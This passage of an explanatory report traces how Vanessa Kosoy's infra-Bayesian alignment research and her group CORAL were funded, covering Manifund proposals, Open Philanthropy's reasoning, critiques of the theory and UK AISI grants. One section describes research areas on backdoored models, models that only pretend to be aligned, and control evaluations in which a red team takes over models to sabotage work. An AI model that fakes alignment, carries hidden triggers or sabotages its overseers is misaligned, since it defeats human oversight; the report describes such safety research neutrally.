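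ALTER also came fairly close to a much larger award. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund calculated how its recommenders would have allocated a bigger budget. ALTER would have received only another $10,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, but another $260,000 if it had been $15 million larger.

### What $400,000 paid for

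The best evidence of CORAL's size comes from Kosoy's Manifund application. Asked how much money she had raised in the past twelve months, she instead reported that the group had spent about $400,000. The amount it raised in that year is therefore not public. The money came from ARIA, the LTFF, MIRI, SFF and a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several effective altruism projects. This was presumably the lottery that had promised ALTER money for a researcher in 2023.

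She did not say how much came from each. The total is $200,000 per person for two researchers, or $133,000 for three if Szucs was there all year. Those figures cover pay, taxes, travel, Ashgro's fee and management. At the same rate of spending, SFF's $140,000 would have lasted a little over four months.

Kosoy's proposal is undated, but she most likely wrote it in the second half of 2025. She described a team of two and wanted to hire a third researcher, which suggests she was writing after Szucs decided to leave, around the middle of 2025. She also counted the LTFF among the past year's funding sources. Its two-year salary grant should have run out in about January 2025, so she wrote the proposal before early 2026 unless she had a newer LTFF grant or had spent the old one slowly. She mentioned neither Open Philanthropy nor the UK AI Security Institute, both of which later supported CORAL.

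### No sign of a Manifund regrant

Some accounts of the agenda hold that regrants through Manifund helped to keep it going. The available evidence does not support this.

In 2023 Manifund began a regranting programme, in which donors delegate budgets to individuals called regrantors. The programme had about $2 million to allocate over six months, and each of its fourteen regrantors had between $50,000 and $400,000. Regrantors could look for projects themselves, or applicants could post a proposal on the site for any regrantor or donor to fund. One person could approve a grant without persuading a committee, and Manifund hoped to complete most grants in less than two weeks.

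A system like this should favour unusual research, because one enthusiast is enough to get a project funded. In a discussion of the launch, one experienced grantmaker liked the LTFF's practice of averaging several people's votes, and said they had done their own best grantmaking in a team. Averaging protects donors from one person's poor judgment, but it can also leave a project unfunded when only one well-informed voter understands it. Kosoy's work was likely to divide voters in this way.

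Manifund shows her proposal as "not funded", with $0 raised. The third researcher would have worked on compositional learning, agents that reason about their own thinking, or problems with several agents. She thought the project might fail if the group found nobody suitable, hired someone who wasn't skilled enough, or chose an unproductive line of research. The first two risks had precedents at ALTER, whose prize had drawn a single entry and whose first hire had been disappointing.

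The cost may have been an obstacle. One researcher, at $133,000 to $200,000 a year, would have used up the whole budget of some of Manifund's original regrantors and much of the budget of most others. No regrantor commented on the proposal, so their reasons are unknown.

The other proposal, *Grant for Research into Infrabayesian Physicalism (GRIP)*, came from Paul Rapoport, a mathematician with a doctorate from outside Kosoy's group. Rapoport offered to write a clearer introduction to infra-Bayesianism and to try for a major result that could win ALTER's $50,000 prize. A first draft of the introduction already existed, and a few people had used it. With more money, Rapoport would have brought in a collaborator, Charles Wittel, to write a companion for less mathematical readers. The two might then have trained an agent to solve decision puzzles such as Transparent Newcomb, in which a predictor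 fills two transparent boxes according to what it expects the agent to do on seeing their contents. Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian agent of any kind in 2026.

Manifund also lists this proposal as unfunded, with $0 raised. It too is undated, but Rapoport must have written it before the prize closed on 1 October 2023. Rapoport had no other funding at that point, which fits with the Center on Long-Term Risk's $9,000 grant that October. The grant paid an outsider to work with the theory, which Manifund's regrantors had not done.

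Manifund publishes the recipient, size and regrantor of every grant, and neither Kosoy's list of CORAL's sources nor ALTER's accounts of its funding includes a Manifund regrant. The two failed proposals don't prove that the agenda never received one, but any such grant was probably small and went to someone peripheral to the work.

The mistaken account may come from confusing two programmes. The FTX Future Fund's $200,000 award for the agenda in 2022 was a regrant. Manifund modelled its programme on the Future Fund's, and people in the field called awards from both "regrants". CORAL's $50,000 speculation grant in 2025 resembled a regrant, since individual grantors approve these advances before SFF's full round is complete, but the money was Tallinn's and went through SFF.

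## Why Open Philanthropy did not fund the agenda directly for so long

Kosoy's list of funders on Manifund did not include Open Philanthropy, although it funded other work at ALTER, where she had a post. ALTER said in July 2025 that Open Philanthropy's grant was for AI policy "and not work in adjacent or other areas". Open Philanthropy eventually funded CORAL directly, more than seven years after Kosoy began publishing on the agenda.

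It is not clear whether Kosoy had asked for money earlier. ALTER was applying to other funders for her work in May 2024, and Open Philanthropy may have been one of them. The restriction to AI policy doesn't show that Open Philanthropy turned the mathematics down, because ALTER may have asked only for policy money. If Kosoy never applied, that would largely explain the delay. Open Philanthropy published a detailed judgment of similar theory in 2017, but it was about MIRI and came a year before Kosoy set out her agenda. Any reason for its treatment of Kosoy is therefore an inference, and the best check is whether it fits the funding that eventually came.

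### Doubts about theories of ideal agents

In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's attempt to describe completely, and from first principles, how an agent should reason and make decisions. MIRI studied agents that are part of the world they model, decisions involving predictors and copies of the agent, and uncertainty about mathematical facts that take too long to compute. Kosoy's agenda covers much of the same ground, and some of her later work uses similar methods. *New paper infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, the forum announcement of Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, notes that the algorithm behind their upper bound forms beliefs in much the same way as MIRI's logical induction.

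Dewey understood MIRI to be arguing that people who don't know how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic and, past a certain level of capability, impossible to correct. Soares replied with an example from the early 1970s, when the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, a small decision that still causes security flaws. Dewey accepted much of the argument, including MIRI's complaints about existing theories, but he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would help anyone avoid the mistakes.

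Dewey was troubled by the lack of a precedent. AIXI, for example, is an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. He knew of no case in which researchers had used AIXI, or any similarly complete description, to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. Researchers might describe a neural network as an approximation of an ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how the network fails.

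Dewey estimated a 20% chance that this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured while researchers did little other work on alignment. He lowered the estimate to 10% after accounting for other research. His preferred alternative was to train an AI to reason in steps that people had demonstrated or approved, an approach that drew on the work of alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A harmful decision would then require a whole chain of approved steps. The AI also wouldn't need to understand people perfectly, since even a rough understanding is enough to tell that they don't want to be killed. One reader objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

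Dewey also gave weight to the opinions of other AI researchers. In 2016 seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other technical work, though it called this conclusion "particularly tentative". It likened the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A MIRI donor thought this unfair, because the hard part can be stating a problem precisely, after which the solution may be easy.

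Not all the outside reviewers were dismissive. One wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews* that logical systems that reason about themselves were an old subject, which Turing had studied, but that fewer people had approached it as engineers and built systems to check actual theorems. MIRI had put forward a paper by Kosoy for the 2016 assessment, so Open Philanthropy's doubts may have covered some of her early work.

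A reader of Dewey's post noticed that the four technical advisers all had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and worried that they shared a blind spot. The reader listed outsiders, including Kosoy, who knew MIRI's research well enough to have advised Open Philanthropy. Someone else replied that at least one of the four, Christiano, knew the theory because he had started out on MIRI's approach before moving away from it.

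Some of Dewey's objections apply less to Kosoy's agenda than to the research he was judging. He worried that ideal theories would need too much computing power, but limited computing power is one of the five problems Kosoy set for her theory. He also complained that few AI researchers supported MIRI's work, but academic reviewers have accepted papers on infra-Bayesianism, though only as mathematics. Dewey said he would most likely become more optimistic if someone applied this sort of theory to an existing AI system. For example, he suggested asking how AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, might fail when it guesses the result of a search too long to finish. In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built a small agent, which shows that infra-Bayesian ideas can be implemented in code, but this is a weaker result than explaining the faults of a system that someone else built.

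Even so, a 10% chance of significant help with a problem this serious is a reason to spend some money. Dewey was "excited to support at least some" of the research because few others would fund it and MIRI could readily use more money. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from drawing AI researchers into safety work, and this research attracted few of them. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep pursuing the approach and find out whether it was more important than it looked, and he was "ambivalent" about funding its growth.

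On this reasoning, Open Philanthropy would pay to keep a modest amount of theory going but would see little need for a second group while MIRI had its own team. MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in mid-2024, which made a group like CORAL more valuable by Dewey's standards. Open Philanthropy's later support for CORAL fits this reasoning well and would be hard to explain if it had thought the theory worthless. However, the people who made the later decision may not have shared Dewey's views.

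### The effort of judging the work

In addition to the outside reviews, Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down better arguments for MIRI's research than the simple one he finally used. That much work may have been worthwhile to evaluate MIRI, which raised over $2 million in 2016, but it is harder to justify for a researcher living on a grant of $50,000 a year.

Infra-Bayesianism is also unusually hard for an outsider to judge. *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes* describes a contest to explain the theory in the language of game theory. The organiser offered $500, and others added $980. No entry did exactly what the organiser had asked, but David Matolcsi's non-technical explanation came close enough to earn 75% of the money, or $1,110. The organiser had seen no other introduction that presented the ideas very differently from the original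 posts.

Matolcsi reported that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood those posts. If Kosoy and Appel were two of them, a funder who wanted an independent expert had one person to ask. A funder could normally turn to academic reviewers as well, but for years the agenda appeared mostly on forums. A commenter on *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, the post in which Kosoy shared her master's thesis, wrote that this is common in alignment research. Authors who don't publish in journals miss criticism and don't reach academics who have already done closely related work.

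Other funders supported the agenda without their own expert assessment. Habryka relied on references for the LTFF, and ARIA had a programme director who already wanted the mathematics. Open Philanthropy had been more thorough with MIRI in 2016, so it might well have put off a small and difficult case until others had checked it. By the time it funded CORAL, ARIA's reviewers had accepted a proposal from Kosoy and academic reviewers had accepted two of the papers. The timing supports this explanation only moderately, because MIRI's team left and Kosoy's group separated from ALTER during the same two years.

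### An informed critic's advice

A grantmaker who wanted an independent opinion could have started with the critical review that Kosoy recommends to people applying to work with her. Matolcsi, who had trained in pure mathematics, wrote it in 2023 after studying her theory for three and a half months as a MATS fellow. He still didn't claim to understand infra-Bayesianism in detail.

Matolcsi doubted that a theory of ideal agents would reveal much about real ones. He thought the approach worked for chess. Minimax, which looks ahead through every possible move and reply, is far too slow to run in full, but it is simple enough that one can prove it never loses to the scholar's mate, a quick checkmate. A strong chess program probably comes close enough to minimax to avoid that checkmate too. Matolcsi contrasted this with Napoleon, who loosely resembled an ideal decision-maker because he had goals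 and sometimes changed his mind when the evidence changed. Studying the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents still would not have helped British generals predict his movements. Matolcsi expected the first AI systems capable of defeating humanity to be more like Napoleon than like minimax.

Kosoy hopes to avoid this problem either by building AI on principles that people understand or by developing a theory of deep learning that shows how trained networks approximate ideal agents. She has written that researchers will more likely than not have a fairly good theory of deep learning within a decade. Matolcsi thought that dangerous AI would arrive before anyone could build it on understandable principles. He favoured studying deep learning mathematically, but expected the result to look very different from any ideal agent.

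He was also disappointed by how few problems the theory had solved. The posts opened with hard questions about agents, and he had assumed that the long stretches of formulas that followed contained most of the answers, but he found mainly definitions and conjectures. He saw little reason apart from Kosoy's own judgment to think the approach especially promising, though he thought the output was impressive for two people working on hard problems for a few years.

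Kosoy objected that it was unfair to say infra-Bayesian physicalism had no results, since the original article contained some theorems, though no major ones. Matolcsi accepted this but said he was looking for results that mattered outside the theory. He gave the example of complex analysis, which has many beautiful theorems about its own functions but is so widely studied because it also answers older questions, such as how the prime numbers are distributed. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism is supposed to be part of the theory of agents itself, so the comparison with an outside tool didn't quite fit. She agreed that the results on bandits were only toy models, but said they might be necessary steps towards much stronger guarantees. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't help a funder tell whether the results so far are leading towards those guarantees.

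Matolcsi thought the most serious weakness of ideal agents like AIXI was that they can't deal sensibly with traps. Infra-Bayesianism wasn't designed to solve this, and he described Kosoy's plans for handling traps as unexplored ideas. Her 2019 paper covered traps only for a learner with an advisor who avoids them.

He judged the theory more favourably on the problem it was designed for, an environment that isn't on the learner's list of hypotheses. He thought it improved on ordinary learning theory, but he wasn't sure by how much. One of his worries was that an agent could do something plainly stupid and still keep its guarantee. Suppose an agent has learned that touching a hot stove always burns its hand, and its best hypothesis guarantees 5 points a day. If unexpectedly fine weather brings the day's total to 8, and the agent loses 2 points by touching the stove, it still finishes with 6.

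Kosoy answered that a natural algorithm wouldn't touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. She conceded that the guarantee alone does not rule this out, and looked for a stronger condition that would. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

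Matolcsi praised the theory's handling of predictors such as Omega, but another reader doubted that the theory deserved the credit. The original version gives the agent an infinite reward whenever a prediction is wrong. An agent that plans for the worst case then ignores those outcomes, and the reader thought Kosoy might as well have excluded them by hand. Kosoy replied that a newer version doesn't need the infinite reward, and that the theory's real advantage is in learning. An ordinary learning agent can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games against a predictor, but an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it in a large class of them. The class leaves out games where the reward depends on what the agent would do after seeing something that never happens. Kosoy thought that perhaps no learner could succeed at those, because an agent has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something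 the hypothesis rules out.

Matolcsi was most worried by the objection to physicalism's rule that an agent can never want a program to stop. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, he argued that the rule follows from infra-Bayesianism even without physicalism, if one makes the moral assumption, as many people do, that each further identical copy of a suffering person adds less to the total badness.

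Suppose the badness of *n* identical copies is √*n*, so that one copy has a badness of 1. An agent that assumes the worst about everything it can't see may have to assume that a trillion copies already exist somewhere, perhaps inside quarks. The added badness of one more is then

$$\sqrt{10^{12}+1}-\sqrt{10^{12}}\approx 0.0000005$$

Now suppose the agent is offered a deal in which it creates and tortures one such person and a child gets an ice cream. The agent doesn't assume that the ice cream has hidden copies, because those would be good news. It takes the deal even if the ice cream is worth only 0.000001.

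Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow for anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism includes that assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refines its picture of the world. She conjectured that these properties were important for learning but didn't know whether they were necessary, and she mentioned other approaches that might avoid the problem. She had also suggested that an agent with limited room would rather fill it with happiness than with suffering. Matolcsi replied that the same agent would not object to working people to death in labour camps if this let it spread through the universe a little faster.

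He also disliked the kind of AI that Kosoy hoped to build, one that works out what people value and then acts on it with little further supervision. He wanted an AI that would tell people about a strange new argument and then accept their decision. Kosoy said she wasn't calling for anyone to build an AI of the kind she had in mind on the first philosophical assumptions that had occurred to her. She hoped research would eventually justify enough confidence to build one, and expected to learn a lot even if it didn't.

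Matolcsi's review gives a grantmaker several reasons for caution, but it is a weak argument against paying Kosoy. He was writing for newcomers, whom he advised to try their own ideas first, and he explicitly supported her continuing her work. His harshest criticism was of physicalism and the alignment protocol Kosoy based on it, so a funder could have accepted all of this criticism and still paid for research on regret bounds.

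The review is a better argument against paying for the group to grow than against paying Kosoy's salary. If newcomers would do better to develop their own theories, money for a third or fourth infra-Bayesian researcher might be more useful elsewhere. The review's first objection could justify refusing even Kosoy's salary, but only for a funder who expected AI similar to today's to become dangerous soon. There is no public record of whether anyone at Open Philanthropy used the review.

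### A preference for work on existing models

By 2025, the technical research Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund was about language models. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) is a guide to a request for proposals in technical AI safety, on which it planned to spend about $40 million. The guide lists 21 research areas and marks seven as favourites, all of which involve testing, controlling or examining trained models. One covers backdoors, which are hidden triggers that researchers build into a model to see whether safety training removes them. Another covers experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned.

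"Control evaluations", also among the favourites, are a good example of what Open Philanthropy expected. Researchers choose useful tasks that also give a malicious model a chance to do harm. A "blue team" designs a system that uses AI models to do the tasks safely. A "red team" then takes over some of the models and tries to sabotage the work before the blue team shuts them down. The researchers can then count how often the sabotage succeeded, and another group can repeat the test with a different defence. A regret bound doesn't give a funder experimental results to compare in this way.

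Open Philanthropy listed theoretical work on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to favour some solutions over others, as an ordinary area. It said it would set a high bar for three other areas, including conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Kosoy's programme looks most like a moonshot. She could have applied, but Open Philanthropy had given her little encouragement, because it recommended in its guide that applicants with a choice avoid the high-bar areas.

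One of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas had an aim that sounds like Kosoy's. Open Philanthropy wanted new ways to improve a model's worst behaviour, since developers had failed to make models reliably obey rules such as never sabotaging the developer. It preferred methods that would stop a model from ever trying to break the rules, ideally without searching through every possible input for the ones that cause trouble. An infra-Bayesian agent also plans for the worst case, but its uncertainty is about its environment. The theory doesn't yet provide a way to find or remove bad behaviour in a trained network.

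Open Philanthropy's support for CORAL, a group that mainly proves theorems, suggests that this preference was not absolute. Open Philanthropy may still have preferred to delay funding theory until there was enough money for it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.) CORAL's yearly spending of $400,000 would have been about 3% of that, a noticeable share for a speculative theory with few outside supporters.

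Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million through its 2025 request, more than three times Transformer's figure for 2024. The two totals may not cover the same kinds of work, but a budget growing at close to that rate would let a funder support lower-ranked projects without dropping its favourites. This would explain how CORAL could get a grant even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had become more enthusiastic about the theory.

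### The size of the group and the money that came through others

In the first few years, Open Philanthropy would have had difficulty funding a group to work on Kosoy's agenda, because no group existed until ALTER began hiring in 2022. After ALTER's first hire proved disappointing, any cautious funder had reason to doubt that the agenda could use more money well.

CORAL's separation from ALTER seems to explain Open Philanthropy's eventual funding better than its headcount does. After the separation, a funder no longer had to judge ALTER's other causes as well, a difficulty that SFF had raised in 2024. The group was no bigger when Open Philanthropy finally funded it, since Kosoy had two paid colleagues in 2024 and only one after Szucs left in 2025. Open Philanthropy was also willing to deal with small organisations, as it funded ALTER's policy work.

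Open Philanthropy may also have felt less need to fund Kosoy because organisations it already supported were paying for some of the work. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, when MIRI was supporting Kosoy as an outside associate, and it has also funded the LTFF and MATS. The LTFF gave Kosoy two grants, in 2020 and 2023, totalling $200,000, but how much of that money came from Open Philanthropy is not public.

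Even a known grant to MIRI can't be divided up among the work it supported. According to MIRI's accounts, Open Philanthropy supplied about 22% of the money that MIRI raised in 2016. If MIRI paid Kosoy $50,000 (the real figure isn't public), spreading the grant evenly across everything MIRI did would credit Open Philanthropy with about $11,000 of her pay. But Open Philanthropy would have been responsible for all $50,000 if MIRI would have dropped its outside associates first without the grant, and for none of it if MIRI would have cancelled some workshops instead. The same problem arises with the LTFF, which pools its donors' money before deciding on grants.

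If Open Philanthropy was relying on these organisations to support Kosoy, it would have had a reason to step in when they stopped. By early 2025 MIRI had turned away from technical research and the LTFF's second grant should have run out. Direct support for CORAL came after both, which is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation also requires that someone at Open Philanthropy kept track of Kosoy's income, and there is no public evidence of that.

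The indirect money is also poor evidence that Open Philanthropy liked the agenda. Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant despite what Dewey called "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, and MIRI itself then decided which associates to pay. MATS likewise let its fellows reach their own conclusions. Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism during his fellowship and ended it by advising other newcomers to look for other research directions.

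## 2026: UK government and Open Philanthropy support for CORAL

ALTER reported in mid-2026 that Kosoy's work at CORAL had funding until about the end of 2027. It said the money came from "a combination of AISI / ARIA and Open Philanthropy funding" and paid for her salary and her research team. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and funds research to reduce them. Kosoy did not mention AISI or Open Philanthropy in her Manifund proposal in the second half of 2025, so both probably committed their money within about a year of it.

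### One UK award or two

ALTER gave no amounts, start dates or conditions for this money. It also didn't say whether "AISI / ARIA" meant one award or two. One seems more likely, because AISI leads a grant fund, the Alignment Project, and ARIA is one of the fund's backers. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, each backer could score applications by its own criteria, and backers other than AISI might issue their own terms. CORAL could therefore have won a grant through AISI's competition and received the money from ARIA.

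In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak thanked ARIA and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) for supporting their paper on bandits. They did not thank AISI, which would be odd if AISI were funding CORAL directly. ARIA's support might have come through Kosoy's earlier project in the Safeguarded AI programme. But the programme's first phase was due to end in September 2025, and the paper grew out of a few months of work in 2026, so ARIA would have had to renew the project for a second year.

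If ARIA paid for an award that AISI selected through its competition, the award counts only once toward the agenda's total funding. The UK money would then have come from an agency that had known Kosoy's work since 2024, so it would be slightly weaker evidence of new interest than a grant from AISI's own budget.

Open Philanthropy is not on the Alignment Project's list of backers, so its grant to CORAL was probably separate. ALTER called the funder "cG" when it described its own grant and "Open Philanthropy" when it described CORAL's. CORAL's grant may date from before the funder changed its name in November 2025, or ALTER may have used the two names interchangeably.

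### How the Alignment Project chose its grantees

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million). That was well above Transformer's estimate of what Open Philanthropy spent on such work in all of 2024. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

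AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. An applicant had about a 1 in 13 chance at the start and about a 6 in 10 chance once shortlisted, so the first cut mattered most. AISI planned to do the shortlisting in a week, between the deadline of 10 September and the announcement of results on 17 September. Reviewers could not learn infra-Bayesianism in that time while reading hundreds of other proposals, so CORAL's chances must have depended a good deal on whether they already knew the work or trusted its record.

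AISI judged these first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Actionability was probably the hardest for CORAL. AISI wanted "clear, tangible outputs" that could contribute to real applications, policy or the safe development of AI systems. A regret bound is a definite output, but CORAL would have had to argue that it leads, through several further steps, towards a safer system.

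Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped them improve the full proposal, including its budget and its explanation of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a panel that excluded the sponsors made the final assessment. This arrangement suits difficult theory better than most grant rounds do, because Kosoy could have spent a month explaining her plans to someone whose job was to understand them before people with no stake in the proposal made the decision.

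The 60 awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. An even split of £27 million would give each project £450,000, though some of the support was computing credits, for which CORAL has had little use. CORAL spends $400,000 (about £300,000) a year, so the smallest award would have funded it for two months and the largest for more than three years. The range alone is therefore a poor guide to CORAL's share.

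AISI planned to issue agreements in November 2025 and expected projects to last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default. A 24-month project would end around the end of 2027, which is when ALTER said CORAL's funding would run out. If AISI funded CORAL for only one year, Open Philanthropy would have to cover most of 2027 alone.

AISI pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. ARIA may have set different conditions, but under AISI's terms, a group spending $33,000 a month needs at least that much in hand before the first payment arrives. Philanthropic money is useful for covering this early spending, even when a government grant eventually covers every cost.

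### Questions Kosoy had already asked

In its description of the research it hoped to fund, UK AISI said it had deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates", one of which was learning theory. Most of the questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* are about neural networks, such as why a model that behaves well in training may behave badly in a new situation. But seven questions cite Kosoy's work or mention infra-Bayesianism by name. One refers to the fifteenth research direction in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, so whoever wrote it had read her programme closely.

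These questions overlap with all three priorities that Kosoy named for CORAL in her Manifund proposal. The closest match is compositional learning. AISI wanted guarantees for agents that could run on real hardware. It asked for a way to write hypotheses that gives simpler ones more weight and lets a learner compute its best plan in time polynomial in the length of the description. It suggested two of Kosoy's ideas as starting points, including the string machines she had worked on with Cataltepe. Kosoy hopes this theory will explain why deep learning generalises as well as it does, or lead to competing algorithms with stronger guarantees.

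Her second priority is a theory of metacognitive agents, which reason about their own thinking. She expects it to help agents deal with traps. AISI asked for an algorithm that keeps regret low when the world contains traps and none of the learner's hypotheses is true. It proposed testing the algorithm on password-guessing games.

A small example shows why such games are hard. Suppose a machine pays 1 a round once a player enters the right four-digit code, but locks for good after one wrong entry. A player who knows the code earns 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. A learner who has to guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so its expected regret is almost the full 1,000 whatever method it uses. Either theorists need a fairer benchmark than the fully informed player, or the learner needs a way to find the code without trying it. Sometimes it can do so by thinking. If the code were the last four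 digits of the result of a long calculation, for example, the learner could do the calculation before entering anything. In another of its questions, AISI asks for performance guarantees for agents that can run such computations.

CORAL's third priority is the behaviour of several agents together, where ordinary learning theory faces the grain-of-truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak describe it with two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other is using some strategy from a class *H*, but a strategy that does well against everything in *H* may not itself belong to *H*. If *H* is the set of strategies that look back at most ten rounds, a player trying to learn which one it faces will probably have to look back further. If Bob does this, Alice's assumption about him is false.

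An infra-Bayesian learner needs only a partial description of its opponent, which might avoid the problem. AISI asked whether anyone could prove that infra-Bayesian learners settle into an approximate Nash equilibrium when they meet new opponents every round. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. AISI also asked how much the learners could lose in the worst case.

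AISI also hoped to connect Kosoy's mathematics to existing AI models, an area where CORAL has done much less work. In her work on ambiguous online learning, where a predictor may name several outcomes at once, Kosoy defined a measure of how hard a class of rules is to learn. AISI asked whether a version of this measure for neural networks could predict how well a model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Answering this would require experiments on trained models, and Kosoy's budget for a third researcher in 2025 included no money for computing. CORAL could fit AISI's call well without addressing every question in it.

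### A third researcher and a faster learner

CORAL seems to have gained the third researcher that Manifund's donors had not funded. Vinayak Pathak, who wrote the October 2026 paper with Kosoy, lists CORAL as his only affiliation and was not part of the two-person team in her Manifund proposal. The new grants probably pay his salary, though neither he nor Kosoy says so in the paper.

CORAL's listed address is in Delaware, where many US organisations incorporate, so CORAL may have set up its own legal entity since Ashgro received CORAL's grants. An address on a paper is weak evidence for that, however, and in mid-2026 ALTER still described itself as giving CORAL some administrative support.

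Kosoy and Pathak's main result is a faster learner for bandits. Their simplest algorithm compares the average outcome with its picture of the world only at the end of each block of *n* rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its regret over *T* rounds is

$$R_T \approx n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first term is the loss from the few blocks in which the learner finds that its model was wrong. The second comes from random noise in the averages, which shrinks as the blocks get longer. Over a million rounds, the best block length is 10,000, and each term is then 10,000.

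Much of that loss is avoidable, because the learner finishes every block even if the first few outcomes are wildly different from what it expected. A second algorithm checks after every round and ends the block as soon as the mismatch is large enough. When it chooses an arm, it also considers outcomes that its current picture excludes, but applies a penalty of weight *λ* according to how badly they fit. Its regret is roughly

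$$R_T \approx \lambda + \frac{T}{\lambda}$$

When *λ* is 1,000, each term is 1,000 over the same million rounds, a tenth of the earlier loss. This is of order √*T*, and no algorithm can do much better on problems of this kind.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the first bound to the second, working from notes Kosoy and Pathak had built up over months of discussion with earlier models. Kosoy and Pathak proved the first bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, and directed AI models in drafting the appendix proofs. They do not discuss what this means for how many mathematicians CORAL needs.

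Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner works when the possible outcomes form a ball. If they form a simplex (a triangle, or the same shape in more dimensions), finding the best arm is NP-hard even for a player who already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard. They want to find other classes of hypotheses that a computer can learn efficiently, and to extend their method to the wider range of problems that Appel and Kosoy studied in 2025, which includes simple reinforcement learning.

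Work on the theory has also continued outside CORAL, with money from Kairos and SPAR. Paul Rapoport, whose Manifund proposal had raised nothing, mentored the fourteen other researchers behind the 2026 infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues kept the computation manageable by storing only the corners of each set of distributions, because the worst case always lies at a corner. If an arm's chance of paying out is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, the agent needs to store only those two numbers.

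They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, which is related to the puzzle that Rapoport had proposed in 2023. The agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent averages $990,000 by taking only the closed box and $11,000 by taking both. The infra-Bayesian agent learned to take only the closed box.

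### Why the funders said yes

New government demand for theory is the best-documented change. Before Kosoy could apply, AISI had published a list of questions it wanted answered, including several of her own. Other theoretical groups also benefited. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy won support for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and a project led by John Duchi will study what data an agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The fund's advisers were also sympathetic to this kind of work. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, told UK AISI that approaches seeking provable guarantees of alignment were "absolutely fundamental", a view very close to Kosoy's comparison of alignment to cryptography.

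Kosoy's record probably helped, since AISI's criteria included a team's experience and past work. By the September 2025 deadline, it included most of the ARIA project and the paper that Appel had presented at COLT. Her work on ambiguous online learning was later accepted at COLT too, and the 2026 *Conference Program* lists her talk. This was too late to affect the application, but she can cite it when she asks for a renewal.

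CORAL's location was less of a disadvantage than it had been. AISI accepted applications from universities, companies, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world, and its five criteria did not include ARIA's test of benefit to the UK.

The effect of CORAL's separation from ALTER is harder to assess. The separation probably simplified the funders' decisions, but it changed budgets and management more than payroll, since Kosoy's salary still goes through ALTER. ARIA had also funded her before the separation, so the old arrangement was awkward but did not rule out funding.

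There is less evidence about what changed at Open Philanthropy. AISI's competition may have reassured it, because independent reviewers had by then examined Kosoy's plans in more depth than most private funders could. That explanation works only if Open Philanthropy decided second, and the order of the two decisions is unknown. The UK money may also have made a grant more attractive, since Open Philanthropy would no longer have to support the whole group by itself.

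### What happens after 2027

The money pays people for a limited time and gives CORAL no endowment or permanent posts. Both sources may run out at about the end of 2027. If the group's costs are still around $400,000 a year, replacing this funding would take almost three times what SFF recommended for CORAL in 2025. The costs are probably higher with a third salary.

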